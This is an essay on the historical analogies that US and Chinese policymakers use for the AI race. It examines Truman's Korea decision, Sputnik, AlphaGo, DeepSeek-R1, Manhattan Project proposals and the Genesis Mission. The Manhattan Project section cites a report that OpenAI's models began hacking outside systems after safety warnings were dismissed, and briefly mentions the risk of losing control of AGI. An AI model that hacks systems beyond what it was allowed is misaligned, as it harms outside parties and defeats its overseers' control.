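# Historical analogies in US and Chinese thinking about the AI race

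## What a historical analogy does for a policymaker

Leaders in the United States and China often compare their competition over artificial intelligence (AI) to events their audiences already know. Four comparisons dominate. Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, stands for a rival's technical success that shocks a country into mobilising. The Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb during the Second World War, is the model for a concentrated, state-led effort to get a decisive technology first. The Cold War arms race is the model for two powers building against each other for decades. Some people conclude from it that the United States should aim to win, and others that both sides should agree on limits. The century of humiliation is the Chinese name for the years from 1839 to 1949, when foreign powers defeated China, occupied its territory and extracted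 concessions. Chinese leaders cite it as proof of what happens to a country that falls behind.

As of December 2026, American companies lead in the most capable AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest publicly available models, which often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Chinese developers make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but these trail the leading American systems by some months. China's largest computing sites also have much less computing power than America's, according to an estimate the research group Epoch AI published in November 2026. The American government restricts Chinese access to advanced AI chips.

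The policymakers in this debate are leaders, officials and legislators, together with the executives and scholars who advise them. Executives are included because private companies build the leading AI systems. These groups habitually reason from history. In a 2018 lecture, Ashton Carter, a former US secretary of defense, called such reasoning the "dominant mental methodology" of real policymakers. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz 2024), a study of how historical analogies sway the public, opens with this quotation.

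### Source, target and lesson

In the usual definition, from the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992), a historical analogy is an inference that if two events at different times agree in one respect, they may also agree in another. The past event is the source of the analogy and the present situation is its target. People who use analogies in politics tend to drop the "may" and assume that the second similarity holds.

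*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) divides reasoning by analogy into three steps. A person first recalls a past situation, the source, then maps it onto the present one, the target, by matching the elements they share. Finally, the person infers that the target shares further features of the source, including some that nobody has yet observed there. To make a prediction, the person reasons that situation X led to outcome Y and today's situation X′ is like X, so X′ will lead to an outcome like Y.

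A policymaker who relies on a historical analogy expects the present case to turn out like the past one. The only ground for this expectation is the assumption that the same causes are at work in both cases, so it matters a great deal whether the similarity is on the surface or structural. Surface similarities are in actors, setting or drama, which need not affect how events turn out. Structural similarities are in the causes that produced the outcome. Two crises may both involve a dictator, a border and an ultimatum but have little structural similarity.

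The lesson of a source event is the causal claim that someone takes from it, and one event can yield several. Ghilani and colleagues showed this with the origins of the Second World War. Some participants read that the harsh Treaty of Versailles of 1919 had helped to cause the war. Others read that the cause was the conciliatory Munich Agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. All of them then read an article that described American policy towards Iran's nuclear programme as either uncompromising or conciliatory, and estimated how Iran would behave. In the first two studies, of 132 mostly Belgian students and 392 British adults, participants expected worse results when American policy matched the mistake they had just read about. The effect was small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation across all four studies, though it was about three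 times as large among people who knew relatively little about the current situation. The participants were members of the public answering a questionnaire, so the result is at most a hint about how officials reason.

Khong studied how officials use analogies, and tested his account on the American decisions of 1965 to escalate the war in Vietnam. He argues that an analogy helps a decision-maker with six diagnostic tasks: defining the situation, assessing the stakes, suggesting a response, predicting whether that response will succeed, judging whether it is morally right and warning of its dangers. The American decision to fight in Korea in 1950 illustrates all six.

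### Truman and the lesson of the 1930s

North Korean forces invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950. The United States had not intended to fight there. In January the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, had described an American "defensive perimeter" in the Pacific that ran through Japan, the Ryukyu Islands and the Philippines but excluded South Korea (Matray 2002, *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined*). The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had consistently opposed sending forces to Korea, and President Harry Truman had twice approved that position, according to *The Munich Analogy*, an article in the encyclopedia American Foreign Relations. Yet within about a week of the invasion he had committed air, naval and ground forces.

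Truman wrote in his memoirs that as soon as he heard the news, he remembered how each failure of the democracies to act in the 1930s had encouraged the aggressors to go further. Memoirs written years later are weak evidence of what he thought that day, but there is also a record from the time. On the evening of 25 June, Truman met his advisers at Blair House, his temporary residence. The Department of State's *Korean Situation* (1950), a memorandum of the conversation, records that the secretary of the air force, Thomas Finletter, stressed the analogy with the years between the two world wars. Finletter said this in private, with no public to persuade. His remark takes up one sentence of the memorandum, which is mostly about aircraft, ships and ammunition.

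Truman compared the Soviet Union and its allies to Germany, Italy and Japan, South Korea to the countries those powers had attacked, and the United Nations to the League of Nations. Tan (2013), in *Analogical Thinking in the US Response*, quotes him as saying that he had believed in the League, that it had failed, and that the United Nations could not be allowed to fail in its first big test. Nobody knew in June 1950 what Moscow would do next, and Truman used the analogy to predict it. The aggressors of the 1930s had gone on to further conquests and then to a world war, so he expected the same sequence. Before the Blair House meeting ended, he told the State and Defense Departments to work out where the Soviet Union would probably act next, though he might have done so without the analogy.

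For Truman, this settled what kind of event the invasion was. He told the country on 19 July that the attack had shown "beyond all doubt" that international communism would now use armed invasion to conquer independent nations. An observer could instead have called it the escalation of a civil war, since two Korean governments each claimed the whole peninsula and their troops had fought along the parallel during 1949. Soviet documents that became available decades later support Truman only in part. Moscow approved the invasion, but the plan came from Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, and Stalin turned it down repeatedly in 1949 before reluctantly consenting the next spring. Stalin's role was therefore quite different from that of Hitler, who chose his own targets.

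Once policymakers saw Korea as the first in a series, its own importance hardly counted and the stakes rose. Washington had left the country outside its defensive perimeter in January, but by July Truman (1950) said in his *Radio and Television Address to the American People* that it involved "nothing less than our own national security and the peace of the world". A Central Intelligence Agency report of 30 June, *The Korean Situation* (1950), also called the implications of an American defeat far-reaching and listed Southeast Asia, Iran, Yugoslavia, Greece and Germany among the areas most immediately affected, but it judged that the Soviet Union did not want a global war at that time.

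The lesson gave Truman a general direction for his response but very little detail. "Appeasement leads only to further aggression and ultimately to war", he said in the same address, and aggression therefore had to be met firmly. This ruled out a purely diplomatic protest but left open whether to send supplies, aircraft or infantry. At Blair House General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that the United States had to draw the line somewhere, and Truman agreed. But Bradley and Frank Pace, the secretary of the army, doubted the wisdom of sending ground units, and Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, opposed it. That night Truman ordered only supplies for the South Koreans, a survey group, ships to Japan, and air cover for the evacuation of Americans. He sent ground troops only when the South Korean army proved unable to hold. The military situation influenced how far he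 went at least as much as the analogy did. In July he asked Congress for about $10 billion to enlarge the armed forces, including forces beyond what Korea required, which makes more sense if he saw Korea as the first of many attacks than if he saw it as an isolated war.

The democracies had mostly failed to resist aggression in the 1930s, so Truman could learn from that decade what harm inaction did, but not whether firmness would succeed. For that he turned to Greece, where American aid from 1947 had helped the government defeat a communist insurgency. The Korean War Legacy Project describes Truman pointing to the Middle East on a globe and telling his staff that if the United States stood up to the Soviets as it had in Greece, they would take no further steps. According to Tan, he called Korea "the Greece of the Far East". The analogy was loose, because the United States had sent Greece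 money, equipment and advisers, but had not sent an army to fight an invasion.

The moral judgement needed little argument, because everyone in Truman's audience already knew who had been the aggressor and who the victim in the 1930s, and what to think of the governments that had stood by. Truman called the North Korean attack "raw aggression" and a violation of the United Nations Charter. The Charter would have supported that verdict without the analogy. The comparison with the 1930s added that a government that stayed out of Korea would be guilty of appeasement, an accusation few politicians could risk after Munich.

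The last of Khong's tasks is to warn of dangers. The lesson of the 1930s made the danger of doing too little vivid but included no comparable warning about doing too much. In an address of 1 September, published by the Truman Library (1950), Truman said that the free nations had faced two possible courses, and he called the one they had rejected, diplomatic protest alone, the "sure road to world war". His advisers had to look elsewhere for the dangers of doing too much. At Blair House they discussed Russian jets near Shanghai and the chance that Soviet forces would join in, and the intelligence report of 30 June noted that Moscow had sizeable Chinese forces available to it. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, refused to base American action on the assumption that the Russians would stay out.

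The greatest danger came from the campaign's success. In the autumn, with the North Koreans in retreat, Truman ordered General Douglas MacArthur to advance beyond the parallel and unify the country. *The United States and the Causes of War* (Ellis, 2026) describes how China, alarmed by foreign troops approaching its border, attacked in November and surprised American leaders. The fighting continued until the ceasefire of July 1953. The Munich analogy describes a power that keeps expanding until someone stops it. It gives policymakers little help with a neighbour that goes to war because it feels threatened, which is at least part of why China attacked.

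Truman could not control how others used the lesson of the 1930s. Abraham Ribicoff, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, had drawn the same parallel to support intervention. The Republican senator William Knowland later called even talk of a neutral zone in Korea appeasement, and MacArthur said the same of a British idea for a demilitarised zone south of the Yalu River, the border with China. Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951 after months of disputes. American Foreign Relations treats this as a case of a general pushing an analogy too far, but MacArthur had a point about its logic. If every concession invites the next attack, it is hard to say where firmness should stop, and Truman had to look beyond the 1930s for reasons to limit the war.

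### Three contests called the AI race

"The AI race" is much less definite than the event to which Truman applied his analogy, which had a date and a line on a map. The phrase covers the claim that the United States and China are competing to be first or strongest in AI, but people who use it can mean any of three contests.

One AI race is the contest to build the most capable models. Its imagined end point is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. (Since September 2026 the White House has also used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI, so the word in an official American text may not refer to AI this capable.) People who think of the race this way often expect the winner to gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose terms on rivals. If they are right, getting there a few months earlier could matter enormously.

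A different contest is over which country makes better military use of AI in its weapons, intelligence services and cyber operations. Having the best model is not enough, because armed forces also need data, hardware, training and commanders who trust the system for the right tasks. This contest has no obvious end, since each side can respond to what the other deploys.

The third contest is over economic adoption. On this view AI, like steam and electricity, is a general-purpose technology that spreads through the whole economy and that users improve as they go. The advantage goes to the country whose factories, hospitals and offices make the most of it, perhaps over decades, though both countries can grow richer at the same time. A country could build the world's strongest model and still lose this contest if its firms were slow to use it.

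A policy that helps in one contest may do little in another, or even do harm. Secrecy about a frontier model might protect a lead of some months while keeping the model from firms that would have put it to use. Policymakers therefore need to know which contest an analogy for "the AI race" describes before they can check whether it fits. The Manhattan Project fits most naturally with the contest for the most capable models, and the Cold War arms race with military use. The century of humiliation links economic backwardness to military defeat, so it covers two of the contests. Sputnik is the most flexible of the four because its lesson is about how to react when a rival gets ahead, which can happen in any of the contests.

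## The Sputnik analogy and the call to mobilise

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. It was an aluminium sphere slightly larger than a basketball, weighed about 180 pounds and did little except transmit a regular radio beep. The launch did not surprise the American government, and it is unclear how frightened the public was, but the country did go on to make the effort that landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. Anyone who calls an event in AI a "Sputnik moment" relies on some form of the popular version, in which the launch took the government by surprise, terrified the public and pushed the country into that effort.

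### What Eisenhower knew

President Dwight Eisenhower had expected a Soviet satellite for some time. Ryan and Keeley, in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, list the warnings he received. In December 1955 the estimate was that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 that they could do it before the end of the year. The article appeared in the journal of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), and the agency has an interest in showing that it did its job, but the minutes of the National Security Council (1957) support the article's account. On 10 October Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, told the council that the launch had not come as a surprise, and the minutes record no objection from the president or anyone else.

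The United States could probably have launched a satellite before the Soviet Union. In 1955 the Eisenhower administration chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket over an Army proposal that promised a launch about a year earlier. Officials wanted the satellite to look like peaceful science and did not want it to expose military rocketry or slow the missile programme. Eisenhower also hoped to establish that a satellite may pass over any country without permission, which would make it easier to fly American spy satellites. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *What Eisenhower Did Not Reveal*, he held back the Army's team, which could have launched in January 1957, partly because an American propaganda coup might have spoiled the appearance of cooperation in space. Sputnik then crossed nearly every country on earth, and no government protested. On 8 October Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary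 of defense, said that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", according to American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*.

Eisenhower misjudged the effect on public opinion, which his advisers had also warned him about. Nelson Rockefeller, one of his special assistants, wrote in May 1955 that the prestige at stake made this "a race that we cannot afford to lose". At the meeting of 10 October 1957, Arthur Larson, who ran the government's information service abroad, said that repeated defeats of this kind would do tremendous damage, and asked whether anyone had plans for a manned satellite or a flight to the Moon. Eisenhower answered that the country could not try to outdo the Russians in every field of research. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, feared instead that the launch would pull all of American science into a race to do everything before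 the Russians did. The president told the council to say in public that they had a good plan and would stick to it. A week later, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) reported that American prestige had suffered a severe blow and that allies were worried about the military balance.

Accounts differ on how alarmed the American public was. Ryan and Keeley write that "Americans panicked", but the social psychologist Donald Michael, who reviewed the polls a year after the launch, thought otherwise. In *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), he discussed a survey in which 13 percent of people believed the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 percent thought it was at least level. Michael thought any trauma had occurred in Washington, where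 officials mistook newspaper coverage for public feeling and many people used the occasion for "personal axe-grinding". The mood may have darkened later. By the end of 1957 the Soviets had orbited a second satellite, and the first Vanguard rocket meant to orbit one had lost thrust after two seconds and exploded. American Heritage cites a Gallup poll in which half of Americans believed that the Soviets led in missiles. This fear fed the belief in a "missile gap", which turned out to be false.

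### What the alarm produced

Eisenhower's plan to carry on as before did not last. On 7 February 1958 the secretary of defense signed the directive that created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), according to DARPA's *ARPA is born*. ARPA began with space technology, missile defence and solid rocket fuel, and later paid for the computer network from which the internet grew. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened on 1 October with 8,000 employees and an annual budget of $100 million. Both came from an existing aeronautics agency, so at first NASA was more a reorganisation than an expansion. By the end of December it had also taken over Army and Navy space projects, and its appropriations had passed $330 million, according to NASA's history.

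The National Defense Education Act, signed on 2 September, lent money to students and supported the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the National Defense Education Act*, Eisenhower (1958) called it "an emergency undertaking" that would end after four years, but Congress later extended it. The word "defense" was in its name to improve the bill's chances of passing, an idea the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center credits to Stewart McClure, a Senate committee clerk.

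This record is the best argument for the analogy. Governments easily neglect research and education because the benefits arrive long after the next election and nobody notices the discoveries that were never made. A rival's visible success gives legislators a reason to approve money they would otherwise have refused, and the agencies they create keep working after the alarm has passed. This can happen even when the rival is not ahead. *Bad Idea*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, argues that the public drew the wrong conclusion from Sputnik, since the American satellite effort was about level with the Soviet one. It still credits the overreaction with ARPA, NASA, billions of dollars each for education and research, and decades of American technological superiority. Some of this would probably have come anyway. McClure's bill also suggests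 that a shock is most useful to people who already have a proposal ready.

### AlphaGo as China's Sputnik

AlphaGo, a program made by Google's London-based company DeepMind, plays Go, a board game that educated Chinese have played for more than two thousand years. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, the best player in the world, in all three games. Less than two months later China's cabinet, the State Council, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

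Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing, popularised the description of AlphaGo's victories as China's Sputnik moment in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He writes that the 2016 match drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers and set off an "artificial intelligence fever". Axios had already credited the comparison to *The New York Times* in 2017. More recently, Alice Han suggested in her Engelsberg Ideas essay *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* that historians may pick AlphaGo as the true Sputnik moment of the AI race.

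The dates rule out the strongest version of this claim. Ke lost his last game on 27 May 2017, and DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the plan shows that the State Council completed the text on 8 July. Six weeks is very little time to write a document with separate targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030 and get a large bureaucracy to agree to it. The March 2016 match leaves enough time, but Chinese interest in AI predated it. The State Council's "Internet Plus" guidelines of 2015 had already called for faster breakthroughs in core AI technology. Chinese technology giants had also invested heavily "well before the government set targets" (Triolo and Goodrich, *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, 2018).

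Much of the plan's technical content was in circulation by 2016. *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) lists big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media, hybrid human-machine intelligence and autonomous systems as keywords. The plan's goals for 2020 include the same five topics in almost the same wording. Pan also cites the scientific paper on AlphaGo, so AlphaGo was part of the background even to this technical work.

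The opening sections of the plan do not mention AlphaGo. The drafters justify the plan by arguing that AI has become a focus of international competition, that the economy needs a new source of growth, and that problems such as an ageing population call for better public services. They admit that China lags in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The omission of AlphaGo proves little, since a government would be unlikely to justify national policy by citing a defeat in a board game. But the drafters do point to other countries' AI strategies, and a 58-page White House paper published about nine months earlier is at least as plausible a prompt for the plan as AlphaGo. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, saw the plan as a product of ordinary central planning, "not a moonshot", and thought that the science ministry, whose influence was waning,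 had driven it to stay relevant.

AlphaGo probably helped the plan win support inside the government, and may have sped it up. Lee mostly claims that it influenced investors and students, which is easier to believe. He reports that Chinese investors supplied 48 percent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, more than Americans for the first time, though his own fund was one of the investors, so he had reason to talk up the boom. The plan then caused alarm in the US. South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* noted that people began to call it a Sputnik moment for Washington.

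### DeepSeek-R1 as America's Sputnik

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company backed by a hedge fund, released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 rivalled the best American models on several tests and cost far less to use, and anyone could download it. On 26 January the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in one day, and the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 percent.

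Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate minority leader, took up the phrase on 27 January. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Schumer (2025) told the Senate that if Congress did not lead the way, "we are going to fall behind". In a second speech, *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he began by recalling that Sputnik had started the space race "and America won". He warned that if the country fell behind China on AI, it would fall behind "everywhere". He was less worried about R1 than that China might be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He asked for legislation and investment. President Donald Trump did not mention Sputnik but spoke of "a wakeup call for our industries", according to Steidler in *China’s DeepSeek AI Coup*.

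The phrase was still in use after the excitement about R1 faded. In a July 2026 *Washington Examiner* article, *China's Sputnik moment*, Siskind (2026) applied it to Chinese models in general. She wrote that today's Sputnik is "an AI model trained in China by an adversary" that does not share American freedoms, laws or values.

Khong's six diagnostic tasks help to show how these speakers used the Sputnik comparison. Schumer used it to define the release of a chatbot as a turning point in the rivalry between two powers, and to argue that the country's whole economic, military and scientific standing was at stake. He used the Moon landing to predict that a country which mobilises will win. The analogy is less useful for making moral judgements. Siskind's complaint is about China's political system and does not depend on the comparison with Sputnik.

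People who use the analogy agree on doing more, and quickly, but disagree about what to do more of. Schumer wanted public money. Rampell (2025), a partner in Andreessen's firm, began *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* with the same history, including the "expensive crash program" that the federal government launched after 1957, but ended by recommending light regulation, entrepreneurship and open-source software. There may be good arguments for that policy, but the response to Sputnik consisted of two government agencies and a federal spending law, so Schumer's reading is closer to the record.

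A policymaker who thinks of Sputnik learns to fear complacency and falling behind, but learns nothing about the danger of releasing unsafe systems in a hurry, or of a rival answering mobilisation with more of its own. Truman's lesson of the 1930s had a similar gap. The popular story of Sputnik now leaves out Bronk's worry about a race and the nuclear missiles that used the same rocketry. The Intercept criticised the second omission in 2019, and complained that those who wanted to beat China at AI never defined victory.

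### Was R1 really like Sputnik?

The most common objection to the analogy is that R1 did not put China ahead. In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, Huw Roberts of RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes DeepSeek's achievement as greater efficiency. DeepSeek spent $5.6 million on training V3, the model on which it built R1, against an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, though the lower figure leaves out hardware, staff and experiments. It had obtained its Nvidia chips before American export controls covered them in October 2023. Western companies had already experimented with many of its techniques and could apply them with more computing power. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, likewise argues that R1 changed the economics of AI but not the technology. Han points out that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 model on three benchmarks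 but seems to do worse in private tests of real-world tasks.

Defenders of the analogy can reply that Sputnik did not show the Soviets to be ahead overall either. But it did reveal, as Quarles told the National Security Council, that Soviet long-range rocketry was more advanced than American officials had believed. R1 similarly showed that Chinese developers with fewer and weaker chips were closer behind than most investors had assumed. "Sputnik moment" is therefore defensible as a warning that a lead is shrinking, but not as a claim that China has taken the lead, which was wrong in January 2025 and still wrong in late 2026.

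Sputnik was also a state project that depended on the Soviet military missile programme, whereas DeepSeek, as Han stresses, came out of China's private sector and its open-source communities. The Chinese premier, Li Qiang, invited DeepSeek's founder to a meeting, but that shows only that the state was interested in the company, not that it directed the work. A private company's success with limited resources is poor evidence that the United States needs a crash programme, even if a capable Chinese model has the same military and economic uses whoever built it and Beijing can press private firms into service. Unlike the Soviets, who did not publish the design of their rocket, DeepSeek released R1 openly and American companies could build on it, which is partly why Rampell called it a gift.

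Some of the people who used the phrase stood to gain from it. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and Rampell's essay recommends the light regulation that such investors tend to want. The Intercept had noted years earlier that Facebook and Google invoked Chinese competition as an argument against regulation. Schumer said the news was "precisely why" he had already made AI a priority. None of this makes the comparison false, and McClure's tactic in 1958 helped a useful law through Congress. But these interests and earlier commitments are a reason to check whether a recommendation responds to the event or predates it. Trump had dropped President Biden's order on AI safety and announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, before Andreessen posted about Sputnik.

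Roberts describes two developments that would better deserve to be called a Sputnik moment. China might reach advanced AI by a route that American companies have neglected, such as brain-inspired systems. Or Chinese firms might use cheap models so much more widely that American productivity fell behind. Washington would recognise this slowly because no single event like a satellite launch would mark it, and politicians who were waiting for a shock could easily miss it.

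### The Chinese rejection of the comparison

In July 2026 the Communist Party's main newspaper published a rebuttal of the Sputnik comparison on its English website. *Beyond Sputnik* (People's Daily Online, 2026) attributes the comparison to Western analysts who still think in Cold War, zero-sum terms. It says the 1957 launch led to rival blocs that restricted access to their best technology and used it for military deterrence, whereas the "DeepSeek Moment" expresses a Chinese tradition of harmony and shared benefit, in which the purpose of technology is to provide public goods and "not to outcompete rival powers".

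The contrast between a closed rocket programme and an openly released model is fair, but the rest of the history is selective. Sputnik was part of the International Geophysical Year, a programme of scientific cooperation among nearly 70 countries, and the Soviets offered to carry American instruments on one of their satellites. Quarles told the National Security Council that the Americans were looking for a good reason to refuse.

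The account of China's motives is harder to accept. *Beyond Sputnik* counts hypersonic systems, which are mainly weapons, among the country's landmark breakthroughs. The 2017 plan aimed to build a "first-mover advantage", seize the initiative in international competition and strengthen national defence. The State Council was therefore describing AI as a contest between nations more than seven years before Andreessen's post. Chinese officials may still sincerely dislike the Sputnik comparison, which casts their country as the Soviet Union, the side that lost.

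## The Manhattan Project analogy and the case for a state-led programme

The Manhattan Project analogy suggests that the federal government should run the AI effort, gathering the best people, paying whatever it takes and getting the technology before anyone else does. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, writes that people have compared AI to more than fifty things, and that the comparison with nuclear weapons appears to have prevailed.

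### How the project worked

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 under General Leslie Groves. Its only customer was the American government, which paid the bills, owned the factories and took everything they produced. The government's goal was a working bomb that an aircraft could carry. Most of the money went on the industrial plants that made the explosive material, which was uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and plutonium at Hanford in Washington State, rather than on the more famous laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Companies such as DuPont and Union Carbide built or operated these plants under contract.

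The scientists knew from the start that a bomb was probably possible. Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that the scientists could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics. The hard problems were in engineering: how to separate the rare form of uranium that sustains an explosion from the common form, how to make enough plutonium, and how to detonate it. Groves did not know which methods would succeed, so he paid for several at once. Oak Ridge used three processes to enrich uranium, while Hanford made plutonium as a separate route to a bomb. When the physicists found in 1944 that plutonium would not work in the simplest design, they switched to a harder one. After three years the project had two types of working weapon, whereas a cheaper programme that pursued only one route might have had none.

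The project was so secret that most workers knew only what their own job required, and Truman learned what it was making only after he became president. Even so, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed the design of the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949.

The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion in total, which Martin and Halina put at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. At its peak, it took about 0.4 percent of American gross domestic product (GDP), according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025).

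### Why a state might have to build superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a new project in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays. He expected AI to be able to do the work of AI researchers by about 2027. Developers would then run enormous numbers of these automated researchers, make many years of progress in one and reach superintelligence soon afterwards. The first country to get there would have a decisive military and economic advantage. He predicted that Washington would therefore set up some form of government project by 2027 or 2028, writing that "no startup can handle superintelligence".

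Hendrycks and colleagues oppose such a project, but they explain the reasoning behind it well. A developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI that can do world-class research at 100 times the pace of a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A rival who reached the same point a year later would then be about ten years behind at the old pace. The premise looks less speculative than it did in 2024. In November 2026, Hammond wrote in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that the leading models could make mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal in an afternoon, for a few hundred dollars.

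If this is right, there are good reasons to want a government in charge. One is security, because a thief who copies a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) gets most of the lead without doing the research. Foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to try, and a company rushing to market is poorly placed to stop them. A government can vet staff, guard sites and run counter-intelligence, though this may not be enough, as the Fuchs case showed. Governments can also find electricity for huge data centres faster than companies can, by opening federal land, speeding up permits and giving the project's orders priority.

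Legitimacy may matter more than either. Gibbons notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic individually decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. Voters did not choose them and cannot remove them. But she compares their position to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which also makes most Americans uncomfortable. Moving control of superintelligence from a chief executive to a president would make the decision more accountable, but one person would still make it.

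Aschenbrenner's best argument is that a single programme would be safer. Companies that are a few weeks ahead of each other, and a few months ahead of China, risk losing their lead if they stop when something looks wrong. A single programme with a comfortable lead could use part of it to make its systems safe. The events of 2026 made this argument more persuasive. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

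The history gives less support to the claim about decisive advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, but it did not manage to dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* includes this brief monopoly among the lessons people try to apply to superintelligence, and discusses how far the comparison holds. Supporters of a project can reply that an atomic bomb does not help to design the next one, whereas superintelligence could keep widening its owner's lead. That may be true, but the Manhattan Project provides no evidence for this prediction about AI.

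### The Commission's recommendation

The proposal reached Congress in November 2024 through the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. The first of the ten key recommendations in the commission's annual report, *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), was "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All twelve members endorsed it.

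The commissioners proposed two specific measures. Congress should authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense should give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that determines which orders American suppliers must fill first. Tong reported for Reuters in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the commissioners gave no specific investment strategy. They also did not name a director or a site, and the two measures are closer to generous procurement than to a new Los Alamos.

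Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, defended this in an interview with Axios (2025). He said the work would have to be done through contracts with AI companies, and that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry. He was right about the contracts, but DuPont had no bomb business of its own, and Groves decided what it would build. OpenAI and Google have their own products, customers and plans, so a contract alone would give the government much less control.

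The interviewer also asked about the risk of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken acknowledged risks, but mainly answered that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. That answer does not address the possibility that neither government could control what it had built.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has since also examined competition over AI in manufacturing. Its staff warned in the research paper *Two Loops* (2026) that even successful limits on computing power for training might not stop China from building AI advantages in its factories. A race to AGI would do little to prevent China from gaining those advantages.

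### What Washington has copied

Federal officials have used the name freely. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", according to Gibbons. His department later posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", as quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. These were slogans and did not refer to an actual organisation, although the Energy Department has a better claim to the comparison than most because it runs the national laboratories that grew out of the original project.

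President Trump's order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directed the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers, scientific datasets and laboratories into one platform, where researchers would train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields from nuclear fusion to critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one of them. The mission's stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation*, 2025).

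Genesis copies part of the Manhattan Project's structure, with one department coordinating the work and the national laboratories doing much of it. It differs in most other ways, above all because it is a programme for using AI in science and was not designed to win a race to superintelligence. It has at least 20 goals rather than the single one Groves had. Groves's project made a secret weapon for the government alone, whereas Trump told officials to write agreements for sharing data and models with outside partners and rules for commercialising the inventions. He also made the mission "subject to available appropriations", so the order itself brought no new money. FedScoop reported this alongside criticism from Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, who said that a lack of public investment was damaging American science.

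By 2026 the US government was moving towards supervising AI companies instead of building models itself. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing in May to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In the one-page, voluntary accord, the companies promised internal controls, outside evaluation and oversight by independent board members. Basu reported that Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing".

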